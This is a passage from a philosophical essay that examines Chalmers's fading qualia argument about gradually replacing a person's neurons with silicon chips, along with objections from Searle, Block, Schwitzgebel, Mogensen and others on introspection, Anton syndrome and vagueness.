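Suppose Dave starts at L = 0 and each chip lowers L very slightly. His vividness falls gradually from 1 to about 0.71 as L falls to −0.25. Below −0.25, the number under the square root is negative, so no non-zero resting state exists, and the next chip sends H to zero. Mogensen quotes Sebastián and Martínez's description of the system as one that "falls off a cliff". Nobody in the series settles at a vividness of 0.5 or 0.2, although the equation is continuous everywhere.

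Mogensen defends sudden loss on other grounds, but he does not accept this defence of it. He objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think that vividness obeys such an equation, and say only that we should not assume otherwise. He also points out that H still passes through every value between 0.71 and zero as it falls. Whether a given value of H is stable does change abruptly, but stability is arguably not a magnitude, so this is no exception to what Chalmers says about magnitudes. Consciousness might instead require some quantity to be at a stable value, and so end as soon as the stability did. Mogensen replies that the quantity could not be H, because anyone whose experience has any vividness is conscious, whether or not that vividness is about to change. He cannot see what else it could be.

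The strength of the second objection depends on how long the fall takes. If you solve the equation for a very small step past the edge, H stays near 0.71 for a while and then takes about 15 units of time to drop from 0.6 to 0.1. If a unit is a second, someone spends 15 seconds with badly faded experience while describing the uniforms as bright, which is long enough for Chalmers's purposes. If a unit is a millisecond, the drop takes only 15 milliseconds, and the person hardly has time to form any judgement about his faint experience before it has gone. Sebastián and Martínez need something like the millisecond version, but the equation doesn't specify how long a unit is.

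According to *Subcritical Pitchfork Bifurcation*, which covers systems like this model, a system that has dropped to zero does not recover when only the last step is undone. To restore Dave's experience, a surgeon would have to bring L all the way back up to 0. At L = −0.1, then, two people could have the same neurons and chips in the same places, all firing in the same way, but the one who had come from Dave's end of the series would have a vividness of 0.94 and the one who had come from Robot's end would have none. Unless their brains also contained some physical trace of the difference, experience would depend on a person's history as well as his present physical state, which few people who think that consciousness needs biological tissue would want to say.

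The reply weakens Chalmers's case because it shows that a rapid and nearly total loss need not break any law of nature. But the possibility of such an equation is not evidence that experience behaves this way, and a very rapid loss would still count as fading. Sudden loss remains the less likely of the two options, though Chalmers too readily treats it as having no parallel in nature.

### Joe at the basketball game

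If experience fades, there must be someone about halfway between Dave and Robot whose experience has faded considerably but not disappeared. Chalmers calls him Joe. Joe might see faded pink where Dave sees bright red uniforms, and hear a distant rumble where Dave hears the roar of the crowd. Dave has a throbbing headache, but Joe has only the mildest twinge.

This is just one way to imagine fading. Joe's colours might instead have darkened almost to black, or changed in some way that we cannot conceive. But Chalmers thinks that in any kind of fading, experiences must lose their brightness before they vanish, and some fine distinctions must disappear before the rest. If either stayed intact until the last moment, it would be lost suddenly. Joe's experience therefore has fewer and paler shades than Dave's.

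Joe notices none of this. He is an isomorph of Dave, so he exclaims about the vivid red and yellow, complains about the noise, and will describe several subtly different reds if you ask him. If a judgement is a state that plays a certain role in a person's thinking and behaviour, then Joe sincerely judges that his experience is loud, bright and full of detail. Chalmers concludes that Joe is "utterly out of touch with his conscious experience" and cannot get back in touch with it.

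Robot says the same things as Joe, and none of them is true. Chalmers finds this much less troubling than Joe's errors, because in a sense there is nobody in Robot to be wrong. Anyone who believes in absent qualia already accepts that an unconscious system could talk as if it were conscious. Joe's case is awkward for them because he does have experiences and is wrong about them.

Someone who has argued that silicon cannot support consciousness would be in a particularly uncomfortable position if he had the operation himself. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* describes a hypothetical subject, TT, who rejected functionalism before the operation but still insists afterwards that he is conscious. His options include giving up that claim and giving up his rejection of functionalism.

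### The argument in numbered steps

Speaks's three-line version of the argument leaves a good deal unstated. With Joe and the replacement series included, it looks like this:

1. Suppose that absent qualia are naturally possible, so that Robot, an isomorph of Dave, could exist without having any experience.
2. A series of isomorphs could connect Dave to Robot, with only a tiny replacement between one member and the next.
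3. Somewhere in this series, either rich experience vanishes at one tiny step, or some members have experience that is much fainter and coarser than Dave's.
4. Rich experience does not vanish at one tiny step.
5. So some member of the series, Joe, has experience that is much fainter and coarser than Dave's. (From 1, 2, 3 and 4.)
6. Joe is as rational and attentive as Dave, and judges his own experience to be just as vivid and detailed as Dave judges his to be.
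7. So Joe is a rational, attentive conscious being who is massively wrong about his own experience. (From 5 and 6.)
8. A rational, attentive conscious being is not massively wrong about its own experience. (This is the introspection premise.)
9. Steps 7 and 8 contradict each other, so absent qualia are not naturally possible.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but it establishes only that Robot has some experience. Robot might still see blue where Dave sees red.

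The argument depends most on premise 8. Chalmers treats it as one of the most obvious facts we have observed about consciousness, not as a truth of logic. He says that in every familiar case, conscious beings who have the right concepts and are not distracted or irrational can form reasonable judgements about their experience. Block and others think that this begs the question about someone like Joe, or that we can infer too little about him from the familiar cases.

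Premise 3 assumes that each member of the series either has experience or lacks it, which Mogensen denies. Premise 2 depends on whether the replacement parts could exist. Searle denies premise 6, which is less secure than it looks, because two beings with the same organisation are guaranteed to make the same judgements only if judgements depend on organisation.

### Why falling asleep is different

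Experience fades for all of us every night, and nobody finds that paradoxical. Chalmers also mentions the range of animals from people to trilobites, along which experience presumably becomes simpler and fainter. These cases raise the question of why experience couldn't fade in Joe too.

Chalmers replies that in these cases functioning changes along with experience. As you drift off to sleep, you react more slowly and take in less of what people say. You do not believe that you are wide awake and having intense experiences unless you have started to dream, and then your experiences may well be intense. A dog presumably has less rich experience of colour than we do, and it is also worse at telling colours apart. The same happens to us at dusk, when navy and black socks begin to look alike and we mix them up.

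Joe would not mix up the socks. His visual system still responds differently to slightly different wavelengths of light, and he sorts, names and remembers shades as well as Dave does. To accept that Joe is possible, we have to believe that his brain still registers these differences and that he judges that he experiences them, but that he no longer does. Falling asleep would be a model for Joe only if the chips also changed how he functioned. Godfrey-Smith expects this to happen in practice, but Joe would then no longer be an isomorph of Dave, so he would not belong in the series.

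These everyday cases give us no reason to expect someone like Joe, but they do not show that he is impossible. Our evidence that drowsy people have fainter experience comes partly from how differently they function, so we would probably have missed any cases in which experience faded while functioning stayed the same. To rule Joe out, Chalmers still needs the introspection premise.

### Searle's trapped subject

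In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle imagines a replacement whose subject correctly recognises that their experience is fading. Doctors gradually put silicon into your brain and test your eyesight as they go. When they hold up a red object and ask what you see, you see nothing and want to cry out that you are going blind. Instead, you hear your own voice, which you no longer control, say that you see a red object. Your experience keeps shrinking until none is left, while everyone around you thinks you are fine.

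If this could happen, the argument would fail even if the introspection premise were true. Searle's subject correctly judges that he is losing his sight. Only his spoken reports are false, and he does not control them. He therefore does not share Dave's judgements, contrary to premise 6.

Chalmers answers that nothing in the subject's brain could account for beliefs that Dave lacks. Dave believes he is watching a good basketball game, whereas Searle's subject believes he is going blind, and is amazed and desperate to shout. Only a very strong kind of dualist could deny that such a large mental difference must correspond to some difference in brain activity, even if it never affects behaviour. But by hypothesis the subject's brain is doing exactly what Dave's brain does.

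It is hard to see what could give rise to the horrified thoughts. The remaining neurons are a subset of Dave's, and they are firing just as they did when they helped to support his ordinary thoughts about the game. The chips are not a promising source either, since Searle would hardly say that silicon has beliefs. The remaining possibility is that combining neurons with silicon has some special effect that changes nothing either of them does, which Chalmers calls magical. The rule linking brains to beliefs would also be extremely arbitrary, since the same pattern of activity would accompany the thought "pretty colors!" in neurons and "Alas!" in a mixture of neurons and silicon.

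Searle could object that the same organisation need not always bring the same beliefs, because he thinks that beliefs, like experiences, depend on the causal powers of the brain and not just on its organisation. But if silicon cannot support beliefs, replacing neurons should take beliefs away. This gives us no reason to expect the subject in Searle's story to gain new ones, especially ones that describe his situation accurately and in detail. A patient who really was going blind would form such beliefs because his visual system had stopped sending its usual signals to the rest of his brain, but in Searle's subject those signals still arrive.

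Searle would do better to say that the subject's beliefs fade together with his experience. Halfway through the series, Joe would then have faint experiences and few or no beliefs about them. He would not be massively wrong when he remarked on the bright uniforms, because his words would express no judgement. Pylyshyn drew much the same consequence from Searle's view in 1980. Joe would still be conscious, however, and he could discuss his headache, answer objections and correct a slip of the tongue, all without having a view about how he felt. Chalmers would probably find this as hard to believe as the original Joe. The position is at least consistent for someone who thinks that belief needs biological tissue as much as experience does, and Chalmers's remark about new beliefs does not refute it, because it involves no new beliefs.

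### If Joe's concept of red has changed

Joe may also be less mistaken than he seems because of what his concept of a red experience refers to. When Dave thinks "I am having a red experience", his concept plausibly gets its meaning, at least in part, from the experiences to which he applies it. Joe applies his concept to faded pink experiences, so perhaps it now refers to faded pink, and what he thinks when he looks at the uniforms is true. Chalmers raised this possibility in 1996 and accepted that it might explain away part of Joe's error.

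He added that it cannot explain away Joe's errors about distinctions. Suppose that Dave sees ten shades of red in the crowd, each of which looks different to him from the other nine. He correctly judges that the two shades in each of the 45 possible pairs look different to him. Joe makes the same 45 judgements, but suppose that his experience contains only three shades of pink. However Joe's ten concepts are matched to his three pinks, some must share a pink. Even if they are spread as evenly as possible, with four on one pink and three on each of the others, 12 of his judgements are false. To make those true too, one would have to say that Joe's concept of difference had also changed. But he uses the same concept to tell two tunes or two phone numbers apart, and its meaning there has not changed.

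An opponent could try to avoid this result by supposing that Joe's experience dims evenly, like a photograph on a screen when you turn down the brightness. All ten shades would survive, but the differences between them would shrink and disappear together only once they were minute. Joe would therefore not undergo the large, sudden loss that Chalmers objects to. His judgements about distinctions between shades would be true, and a shift in his concepts might make his other judgements true as well.

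This is probably the easiest version of fading qualia to accept, but it requires Joe's concepts to shift a long way. Near the end of the series, his headache would be a tiny fraction as intense as Dave's, yet he would still call it terrible, struggle to concentrate and think about leaving the game early. For his judgement to be true, "terrible" would have to describe a headache that hardly hurts.

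## Whether a half-replaced subject's judgements can be trusted

Chalmers rules Joe out with the introspection premise, which says that a rational, attentive conscious being is not massively wrong about its own experience. The philosophers Ned Block and Eric Schwitzgebel are willing to suppose that someone like Joe would report everything Dave reports, but they deny that Joe's mistakes about his experience give us much reason to think he could not exist.

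### What the premise claims

The premise allows for many ordinary errors about experience, and people do seem to make them. Schwitzgebel's manuscript *AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes a dispute about whether you constantly feel your feet in your shoes. Checking for the feeling may produce it, in which case people who think they constantly feel their feet are like someone who believes the refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever they open the door. People who think they don't may have failed to notice the feeling, or forgotten it. Unless the two groups have very different experiences, one of them is wrong about much of their everyday experience. But the errors in this dispute concern experiences people aren't attending to. Joe is wrong about his experience of the uniforms he is staring at and the headache he is complaining about, where introspection ought to be most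 reliable.

Chalmers supports the premise by appealing to observation. He says we have little reason to expect the "strong dissociation between consciousness and cognition" that Joe would show.

This is an unusual kind of observation, because we can check one thermometer against another but have no separate measure of experience against which to check someone's judgement. What we observe is that people's judgements about their experience fit what is in front of them and what they can tell apart. We then assume that their experience fits too. That is probably right for nearly everyone, but all the evidence comes from beings with brains made of neurons, and it supports two generalisations equally well:

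- Rational, attentive conscious beings are not massively wrong about their experience.
- Rational, attentive conscious beings whose brains are made of neurons are not massively wrong about their experience.

Joe would refute the first but not affect the second. Schwitzgebel calls a similar difficulty the Problem of the Narrow Evidence Base. He argues in *AI and Consciousness* that even if scientists found out exactly what goes with consciousness in humans, they would still need a reason to extend the finding to beings built very differently.

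Chalmers could reply that the second generalisation adds a pointless restriction, but this repeats his argument from simplicity, which will not persuade someone who already suspects that neurons matter to consciousness.

### Schneider's chip test

Schwitzgebel's main objection to Chalmers resembles one that he and David Billy Udell made to a proposal by the philosopher Susan Schneider. Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020) explain in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* that Schneider wants to know whether people could replace their brains with silicon without losing consciousness. She worries that they might not, for two reasons. The chemical differences between carbon and silicon matter a great deal to life, so they might matter to consciousness too. And much of our skilled processing, such as that involved in a practised driver's handling of a car, seems to happen without consciousness,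 so a chip might do a brain region's work without producing any experience.

In Schneider's chip test, engineers suppress the activity of one small part of your brain and let a chip take over its work. You then introspect and report whether any of your experience has gone. If it has, the engineers stop. Otherwise they move on to the next part. If they replace your whole brain and you never notice a loss, Schneider concludes that the chips support consciousness. A long run of failures would count against silicon, but a single failure would not, since the engineers might have made a mistake. She sets aside "sham" chips, designed to send the rest of the brain false signals.

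Udell and Schwitzgebel object that the test has an "audience problem". It is meant for people who would not believe a fully silicon person's claim to be conscious, but those people have no good reason to believe the same claim from someone halfway through the procedure. Replacing the brain gradually does not help, because people sometimes fall into error more easily when they do so gradually.

They illustrate this with a deliberately crude model. Suppose your brain has an introspection module, which detects what you are experiencing by sending signals to other regions and processing the responses. Engineers replace the region that normally produces the feeling of thirst with a chip. If the chip does its job, the module receives much the same response as before, and you judge that you still feel thirsty. You would make this judgement, carefully and sincerely, whether or not the chip produced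 any feeling of thirst.

If the engineers replace the introspection module itself, it becomes unclear whether the half-replaced subject is introspecting at all. Some philosophers, including Chalmers according to Udell and Schwitzgebel, hold that a genuine introspective judgement contains the experience it is about, much as a quotation contains the words it mentions. On this view, genuine introspection cannot be mistaken, but a sceptic can doubt that the subject is introspecting in this sense.

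How far a report supports the hypothesis that experience is vivid, as against the hypothesis that it has faded, depends on the ratio

P(report | vivid) / P(report | faded)

Schneider does not expect her chips to match neurons in every detail. A loss of experience might therefore come with a difference in processing that affected what the subject said, and the ratio might be above 1. Chalmers, however, stipulates that every member of his series says exactly what Dave says. Both probabilities are therefore 1, so the ratio is 1, and Joe's report that the uniforms look bright is no evidence either way.

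### Trusting Joe but not Robot

Schwitzgebel (2024), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, argues that Chalmers cannot simply assume that Joe's judgements about his experience are trustworthy. Chalmers wants to persuade someone who is undecided about whether Robot is conscious. This person does not take Robot's word for it when Robot insists that it has vivid red experiences. If they did, they would need no further argument. But the processes that lead Joe to say the same thing are organised in the same way as Robot's.

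It would be strange to distrust Robot while trusting a subject who differs from it by one neuron. That subject would presumably have lost experience already, however, so the subjects who matter are nearer the middle of the series. Schwitzgebel imagines two of them, not far apart. If Robot lacks experience, we can reasonably assume that the later one does too, but we cannot assume this of the earlier one. Someone who doubts Robot's reports should also doubt the later subject's, and it is then hard to see why they should be confident in the earlier subject's. Schwitzgebel sees no clear reason to extend our trust in Dave down the series rather than extend our distrust of Robot up it.

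He also explains why Joe would make his mistakes. Suppose surgeons have put silicon in Joe's occipital lobe, the region at the back of the brain that handles early vision, but have left his introspection module alone. The module receives exactly the signals it would receive if he were having a vivid red experience. If the silicon produces no such experience, the module cannot detect its absence. Schwitzgebel remarks in a later post, *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (2025), that we should expect introspection to fail in just this sort of case.

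The details of the model do not matter much. If introspection involved the whole brain, it would still be a process leading from causes to judgements, and the replacement parts would preserve that process. Schwitzgebel also does not rely on his long-standing view that introspection is often unreliable in ordinary people, and he could accept that it works perfectly in Dave.

Schwitzgebel doubts that only neurons can support consciousness. He thinks it would be a suspicious coincidence if, of all the behaviourally sophisticated species that probably exist in the universe, we were among the few made of the right material to be conscious. But he objects that the fading qualia argument gives an undecided person no good reason to share this doubt.

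### An argument without Joe's testimony

The best reply on Chalmers's behalf is that he does not use Joe's reports as evidence that Joe's experience is bright. He could make the same argument about a Joe who never spoke.

The undecided person can also consistently doubt what Robot says and find it hard to believe that Joe could exist, because only Joe would be a conscious subject who is mistaken.

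So the objection fails if it means that Chalmers relies on testimony he has no right to use. But a second objection remains, because he still has to explain why Joe is implausible.

Suppose that someone gives absent qualia a probability of 50 per cent, sudden loss 5 per cent, and people like Joe 5 per cent. Chalmers has shown that these numbers do not fit together. If absent qualia require either sudden loss or people like Joe, then

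P(absent qualia) ≤ P(sudden loss) + P(people like Joe)

and the right-hand side is at most 10 per cent. The person has to change something. They could lower the probability of absent qualia to 10 per cent, as Chalmers would like, or they could raise the probability of people like Joe to 45 per cent. The inequality does not tell them which to do.

Schwitzgebel's account of Joe's mistakes is a reason to find Joe more credible. If silicon can do a neuron's work without producing experience, that alone is enough to make Joe mistaken. An undecided person who thinks this through may find that Joe seemed incredible only because they had not considered what would follow if experience depended on what the brain is made of.

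Chalmers can answer that our confidence in introspection comes from a lifetime of finding that people who are awake, sensible and attentive know roughly what they are feeling, not from considering silicon, and that a hypothesis that would break this pattern is less plausible for that reason. This is fair, but it counts only slightly against the rival hypothesis. On that hypothesis, judgement matches experience in ordinary people because their neurons both produce the experience and send the signals on which the judgement depends. It therefore predicts the same pattern among ordinary people as Chalmers's hypothesis does, and differs only over people with silicon in their heads, none of whom have been observed.

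The introspection premise still has some force after this reply, because a general link between experience and judgement is simpler than one that holds only in neurons. But the premise is too weak to persuade someone who has good independent reasons to think that biology matters to consciousness.

### Patients who deny that they are blind

Some real people do seem to be massively wrong about their experience. People with Anton syndrome are blind because of damage to the visual areas on both sides of the brain, often from a stroke, but they deny that they are blind. Their eyes may be healthy, and their pupils still respond to light. They walk into furniture, describe things that are not there, and blame their mistakes on poor lighting or the wrong glasses.

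The syndrome is named after the neurologist Gabriel Anton, who described it in the 1890s. The Roman philosopher Seneca had already described what sounds like a case in one of his letters. A woman in his household had suddenly gone blind and did not know it. She kept asking her attendant to move her to other rooms because she thought the house was dark.

Patients like these are conscious, and they have the concepts they need to describe their sight. If they have no visual experience, they refute any version of the premise that covers all conscious beings. (Some of them may be mistaking vivid mental images for sight, and Chalmers says only that they "likely" have no visual experience.)

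Chalmers answers that these patients are not fully rational. Once someone's ways of forming beliefs have broken down, "anything goes", and they might equally believe that they are Napoleon or that the moon is pink. Joe's beliefs, by contrast, fit together as well as Dave's do. He draws sensible conclusions from what he is told and does not invent stories to cover up his failures.

Patients with Anton syndrome show their irrationality when they keep insisting that they can see after colliding with a chair, and when they make up explanations that anyone else can tell are false. If the only sign of irrationality were that they were wrong about their sight, the answer would be empty, because being massively wrong would be enough to count as irrational and nobody could be a counterexample. The patients' functioning has also plainly changed, since a person who could see would not have hit the chair.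 In this respect, Anton syndrome is more like falling asleep than like Joe's condition, because an observer can detect the change.

The syndrome therefore provides little direct evidence against the premise as Chalmers states it. But it shows that being conscious is not enough to keep someone's judgements about their experience accurate, and that this accuracy depends on mechanisms that can fail. This raises the question of whether those mechanisms have also failed in Joe.

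### Whether Joe is ill

In *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023), Block treats Joe's condition as a pathology, "one of the conditions that makes introspection unreliable", a remark Schwitzgebel quotes with approval. If Joe's experience has faded and he judges it to be vivid, his introspection is malfunctioning. Chalmers counts Joe as healthy because his functions are intact. Block thinks this begs the question, because part of their disagreement is whether intact functions are enough for healthy introspection.

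The dispute depends on what "rational" means in the introspection premise. It might mean that a person's beliefs are coherent and respond to evidence in the usual way. Joe is then certainly rational, because he shares Dave's organisation, but Block can say that we have no evidence about whether rational people with silicon in their brains judge their experience correctly. Or it might mean, in part, that a person's introspection works as it should, by getting their experience right. The premise is then almost true by definition, but it no longer covers Joe. Chalmers has the first meaning in mind, and he needs it, because on the second he would have to settle what Joe experiences before he could know that Joe is rational.

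A petrol gauge may help to show that Block's description is more than a verbal trick, because a gauge can work perfectly and still be badly wrong. The gauge relies on a float in the tank. If someone replaces a full tank of petrol with water, the gauge will still read "full". The needle, wiring and float still respond to one another as they always have. The reading is wrong because the petrol that the gauge was built to track has gone, while the liquid level that drives the needle has stayed the same.

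The car would soon stop, though, and the driver would discover the mistake. No doctor could ever diagnose Joe's illness from anything he said or did, and Joe could never discover it himself, however carefully he attended to his headache. Known illnesses, including Anton syndrome, make some difference to how the patient functions, even if that difference is hard to find. A defender of Chalmers can fairly say that an illness with no functional effect at all would be strange, and that Block has described what Chalmers finds implausible without making it more plausible.

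Block also observes that familiar cases "provide no precedent for such massive unreliability". The lack of a precedent is little evidence about whether Joe could exist, though it may sound like support for Chalmers, who says much the same. A precedent would have to be someone whose neurons had been replaced by working substitutes of a different material, and there has never been such a person.

Block has the stronger position in the exchange about begging the question. Chalmers is the one offering an argument, so Block does not have to prove that Joe is ill. Chalmers can infer from Joe's normal functioning that his introspection is healthy only by using a premise that Block rejects. But Chalmers can fall back on the weaker claim that an undetectable illness of this kind counts against any theory that allows it, and Block's objection does not answer that claim.

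### Experience at the back of the brain

Some theories of consciousness make it seem less implausible that the subject's judgements are wrong. According to Local Recurrence Theory, which the neuroscientist Victor Lamme developed, visual experience arises at an early stage of processing. *AI and Consciousness* describes how this would work. Signals from the eyes reach the occipital cortex, where some neurons respond to colours, others to movement, and others to edges at different angles. These neurons send signals forward to regions that help us remember and talk about what we see, but they also influence one another in loops. If the neurons that respond to colour and those that respond to shape affect each other, the result may be a unified experience of a red square. Lamme thinks that enough of this looping activity produces experience without the regions further forward.

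Supporters of global workspace theories think that information becomes conscious only when the brain makes it widely available for reasoning, memory and speech. If so, a person could hardly have much experience that they were unable to report. On Lamme's view, even a healthy person can have an experience without being able to report it, because one part of the brain produces the experience and other parts have to access it before the person can report it.

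Researchers have not been able to settle which view is right, partly because of the problem that makes the introspection premise hard to test. If the back of someone's brain is very active and they report seeing nothing, a supporter of Lamme can say either that there was too little looping activity for experience or that the person had an experience but could not report it.

Block has long tried to find a way round this. In *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience* (2007), he asks how we could separate the neural basis of experience from the machinery that lets people report it. He proposes starting with clear cases, in which people are completely confident about what they are experiencing and we have no reason to doubt them. Researchers would identify the kind of neural activity that underlies experience in those cases, then look for it in self-contained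 processing systems whose contents the person cannot report. Finding it there would suggest that the person had experiences they could not report.

Block and Chalmers therefore both start from ordinary people who know what they are experiencing. Chalmers extends the link between experience and judgement to Joe, and concludes that Joe's experience must be roughly as he judges it to be. Block instead extends the link between experience and a kind of brain activity. If that kind of activity requires neurons, the silicon parts of Joe's brain lack it, and his judgements are weak evidence of what he experiences. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, similarly suggests that introspection could miss a real change at the back of the brain if the signals to the front stayed the same.

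But a local theory does not by itself make Joe possible. Lamme's loops are a pattern of causes and effects, and a silicon occipital lobe organised like Joe's old one would contain the same loops. If the loops are what matters for visual experience, Joe's would not fade. Anyone who argues that it would fade must also claim that the loops have to run through living neurons, and the comparison between early and late brain activity does not support that claim.

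In Lamme's theory, healthy people have experiences that they fail to report or remember, whereas Joe reports vivid experiences that he does not have. Unreported experience is most plausible when someone is not attending or a stimulus is very brief, and the introspection premise does not cover such cases. So a supporter of a local theory could accept everything Chalmers says about attentive people with ordinary brains.

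These theories do undermine the idea that experience and judgement are too closely connected for one to change without the other. If Lamme is right, they go together in an attentive person because the brain is wired to send signals from the place that produces the experience to the places that produce the judgement. If something else replaced the first place and sent the same signals, the experience could change while the judgement stayed the same. Chalmers's premise would be more secure if a global workspace theory were true, because a change that did not affect the availability of information would then have no obvious way to dim experience. But most supporters of such theories already accept some form of functionalism, so he does not need to persuade them.

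### Whether the premise contains the conclusion

In 2012, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad objected more broadly that Chalmers should have shown, rather than assumed, that a system's causal organisation captures everything that matters to its mind.

This is wrong about the wording of the argument. The introspection premise does not refer to organisation or silicon, and many people who have never heard of functionalism would accept it. But the complaint is partly right. If organisation fixes judgement, any conscious being with Dave's organisation, whatever it is made of, judges that its experience is vivid and detailed, because Dave does. If the being is also rational and attentive, the introspection premise implies that it is not massively wrong, so its experience must be vivid and detailed, more or less as Dave's is.

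This argument has two premises and doesn't involve replacing any neurons. It rules out badly faded experience in every conscious isomorph, including one made entirely of silicon, which is already a large part of what Chalmers wants. He needs the replacement series only to show that Robot is conscious at all. If every conscious member of the series has rich experience, then experience can't fade gradually along the series, and Robot could lack it only if it vanished all at once.

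Together with the claim that organisation fixes judgement, the introspection premise implies that changing the brain's material could never make a conscious person's experience much fainter while their organisation stayed the same. Someone who thinks the material affects how vivid experience is should therefore examine the premise carefully before accepting it.

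## Whether consciousness could become indeterminate along the way

A million grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap. If you apply this rule often enough, you can "prove" that a single grain is a heap. The fading qualia argument also moves from a clear case to a disputed one in tiny steps, and some people object that it must contain the same mistake.

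Chalmers, in *The Conscious Mind*, describes what a real heap argument about Dave would look like:

1. Dave is conscious.
2. If you replace one neuron in a conscious system with a chip, the system is still conscious.
3. So Robot is conscious.

Chalmers never uses the second line. He denies only that swapping in a single chip could end rich experience. He rejects cases like Joe's because Joe would be badly wrong about his own experience, and that reason does not depend on the sorites paradox.

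This answers the objection, but Chalmers considers only a continuum of fainter and fainter experiences. In a 2025 paper in *Synthese*, Mogensen proposes another, along which it becomes less and less true that there is any experience at all, though nobody's experience becomes fainter.

### Neither true nor false

Vague words have borderline cases. A man of 190 centimetres is tall and a man of 160 centimetres is not, but a man of 178 centimetres may be neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and measuring him again would not settle the question. Many philosophers conclude that the sentence "He is tall" is neither true nor false in his case, which they call a *truth-value gap*.

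Supervaluationism is a theory of such gaps that considers all the acceptable ways of making a vague word precise, which philosophers call *sharpenings*. One sharpening of "tall" might draw the line at 176 centimetres and another at 180, but none would draw it at 150, because someone just over that height is clearly not tall. A sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and neither if it is true on some and false on others. Some philosophers add *degrees of truth*, so that a sentence true on four-fifths of the sharpenings is truer than one true on a fifth of them.

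Mogensen applies these ideas to the series from Dave to Robot. Near Dave's end, each person determinately has exactly Dave's vivid experience of the game. In the middle, it is indeterminate whether a person has that experience, but he determinately has no other, so it is indeterminate whether he has any experience. Near Robot's end, each person determinately has no experience.

Suppose the series is shortened to ten people, with Dave at stage 1 and Robot at stage 10, and there are just five acceptable ways to draw the line (sharpenings), which put the last conscious person at stage 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7. The table gives the share of sharpenings on which each description of a person is true.

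| Stage | Has Dave's vivid experience | Has a fainter experience | Has no experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 8 to 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Nobody in this series has faded experience. There is also no particular step at which we can truly say that experience vanished. "Stage 5 has Dave's experience and stage 6 has none" is true on only one of the five sharpenings, so it is not true, and the same goes for every other pair of neighbours. In a series of a hundred billion people, with a correspondingly large number of sharpenings, the degree of truth would fall by a minute amount at each step. (The table does have a sharp edge between stages 3 and 4, where indeterminacy begins. The usual reply is that it is also vague which sharpenings are acceptable.)

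Indeterminacy is also compatible with the introspection premise. On each sharpening, Joe either has Dave's vivid experience and describes it correctly, or has no experience and so is no more a counterexample than Robot is. He is not, on any sharpening, a conscious person who is massively wrong about his experience.

Joe would still be wrong to say that he was definitely conscious. Mogensen does not find this troubling, because anyone who believes in absent qualia already accepts that Robot would make the same mistake. Chalmers bases the introspection premise on observations of conscious people. Nobody has observed an uncontroversial case of someone whose consciousness was indeterminate, so Joe's mistake would not contradict any pattern that we know of.

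### A bronze statue that turns to gold

Mogensen needs a reason to expect this pattern, because anyone could escape a dilemma by declaring the awkward cases indeterminate. His reason comes from the view that consciousness is essentially a kind of activity in neural tissue, much as water is essentially H2O and another clear, drinkable liquid would not be water.

The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene describes conscious experience in humans as involving a "coherent brain-scale assembly", in which widely separated groups of neurons synchronise and together encode a single representation. He sees no reason why a simulation of the right brain architecture could not be conscious, but someone with a biological theory can say that Dave's experience is one such large-scale pattern of brain activity, and that any different experience would be a different pattern. Joe's chips do exactly what Dave's neurons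 do, so the same pattern occurs in both their heads, and the pattern that would be an experience of faded pink never occurs. It becomes doubtful only whether Joe's pattern still counts as *brain* activity, since presumably no exact proportion of the active matter has to be neural.

Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers replace with gold, a tiny piece at a time, without changing its shape. At some point it becomes indeterminate whether there is a bronze of Aristotle on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze of anyone else.

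The comparison explains why Joe would not have a fainter experience, but it also shows what many people will dislike about the proposal. Whether a half-gold statue counts as a bronze depends partly on how we use the word "bronze", but whether Joe has a throbbing headache does not seem to depend on how we use the word "brain". Mogensen could reply that a decision about the word would only change how we describe Joe. It would not give him a headache or cure one, just as a decision about "bronze" would not alter the statue. This reply will not satisfy anyone who thinks there is a fact about whether Joe's head hurts beyond the facts about what his neurons and chips are doing.

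Chalmers does think so. In *Orthodox property dualism+the linguistic theory of vagueness=panpsychism*, Goff (2014) argues that if orthodox property dualists, who treat experience as a further property of this sort, think vagueness comes from language, they must deny that it can be vague whether something is conscious. So Chalmers has a reason of his own to resist Mogensen. But the fading qualia argument is supposed to work against people who think experience is a biological process, and they need not share this reason.

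### A sentence in fading pencil

On each of the five sharpenings, someone in the series of ten is the last person with Dave's experience. The sentence "Some step in the series ends Dave's experience" is therefore true on all five, and so simply true, although no particular step ends his experience on all five. Mogensen recognises that this may look like sudden loss after all.

Epistemicists, such as the philosopher Timothy Williamson, accept sharp boundaries more openly. They think every vague word has one, but that we cannot find out where it is. On this view, there is an exact height at which a man becomes tall, and a particular neuron whose replacement means that Joe no longer has a brain. If his experience requires a brain, it stops when that neuron is replaced.

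Mogensen's second response is to accept this and deny that it is absurd. He imagines writing the sentence "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" repeatedly down a page, pressing more lightly each time, until the pencil leaves no sentence. The writing fades gradually, but as long as there is a sentence on the line, it represents socks of exactly the same bright yellow. The representation of bright yellow socks then disappears all at once, when there is no longer a sentence.

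In such cases, philosophers distinguish the *vehicle*, here the pencil marks, from the *content*, which is what the vehicle represents. Experiences have content too. Part of Dave's experience represents a yellow triangle of cloth on a player's jersey, although the experience itself is presumably neither yellow nor triangular. Mogensen suggests that as chips replace neurons, the vehicle of Dave's experience decays while its content stays the same, until no vehicle remains.

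This would also explain why Joe notices nothing. In 1903, G. E. Moore pointed out that when you try to attend to your experience of a blue sky, you end up attending to the blue of the sky. If we learn what our experiences are like mainly through what they represent, Joe would find it very hard to detect a change in the vehicle while the content stayed the same. He would be ignorant of something about his experience, but not wrong about how bright the uniforms look to him.

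Chalmers would still count this as a sudden loss, and Mogensen agrees. But Mogensen argues that the pencil example makes such a loss intelligible, because the content disappears all at once even though the graphite thins gradually and no law of nature breaks down.

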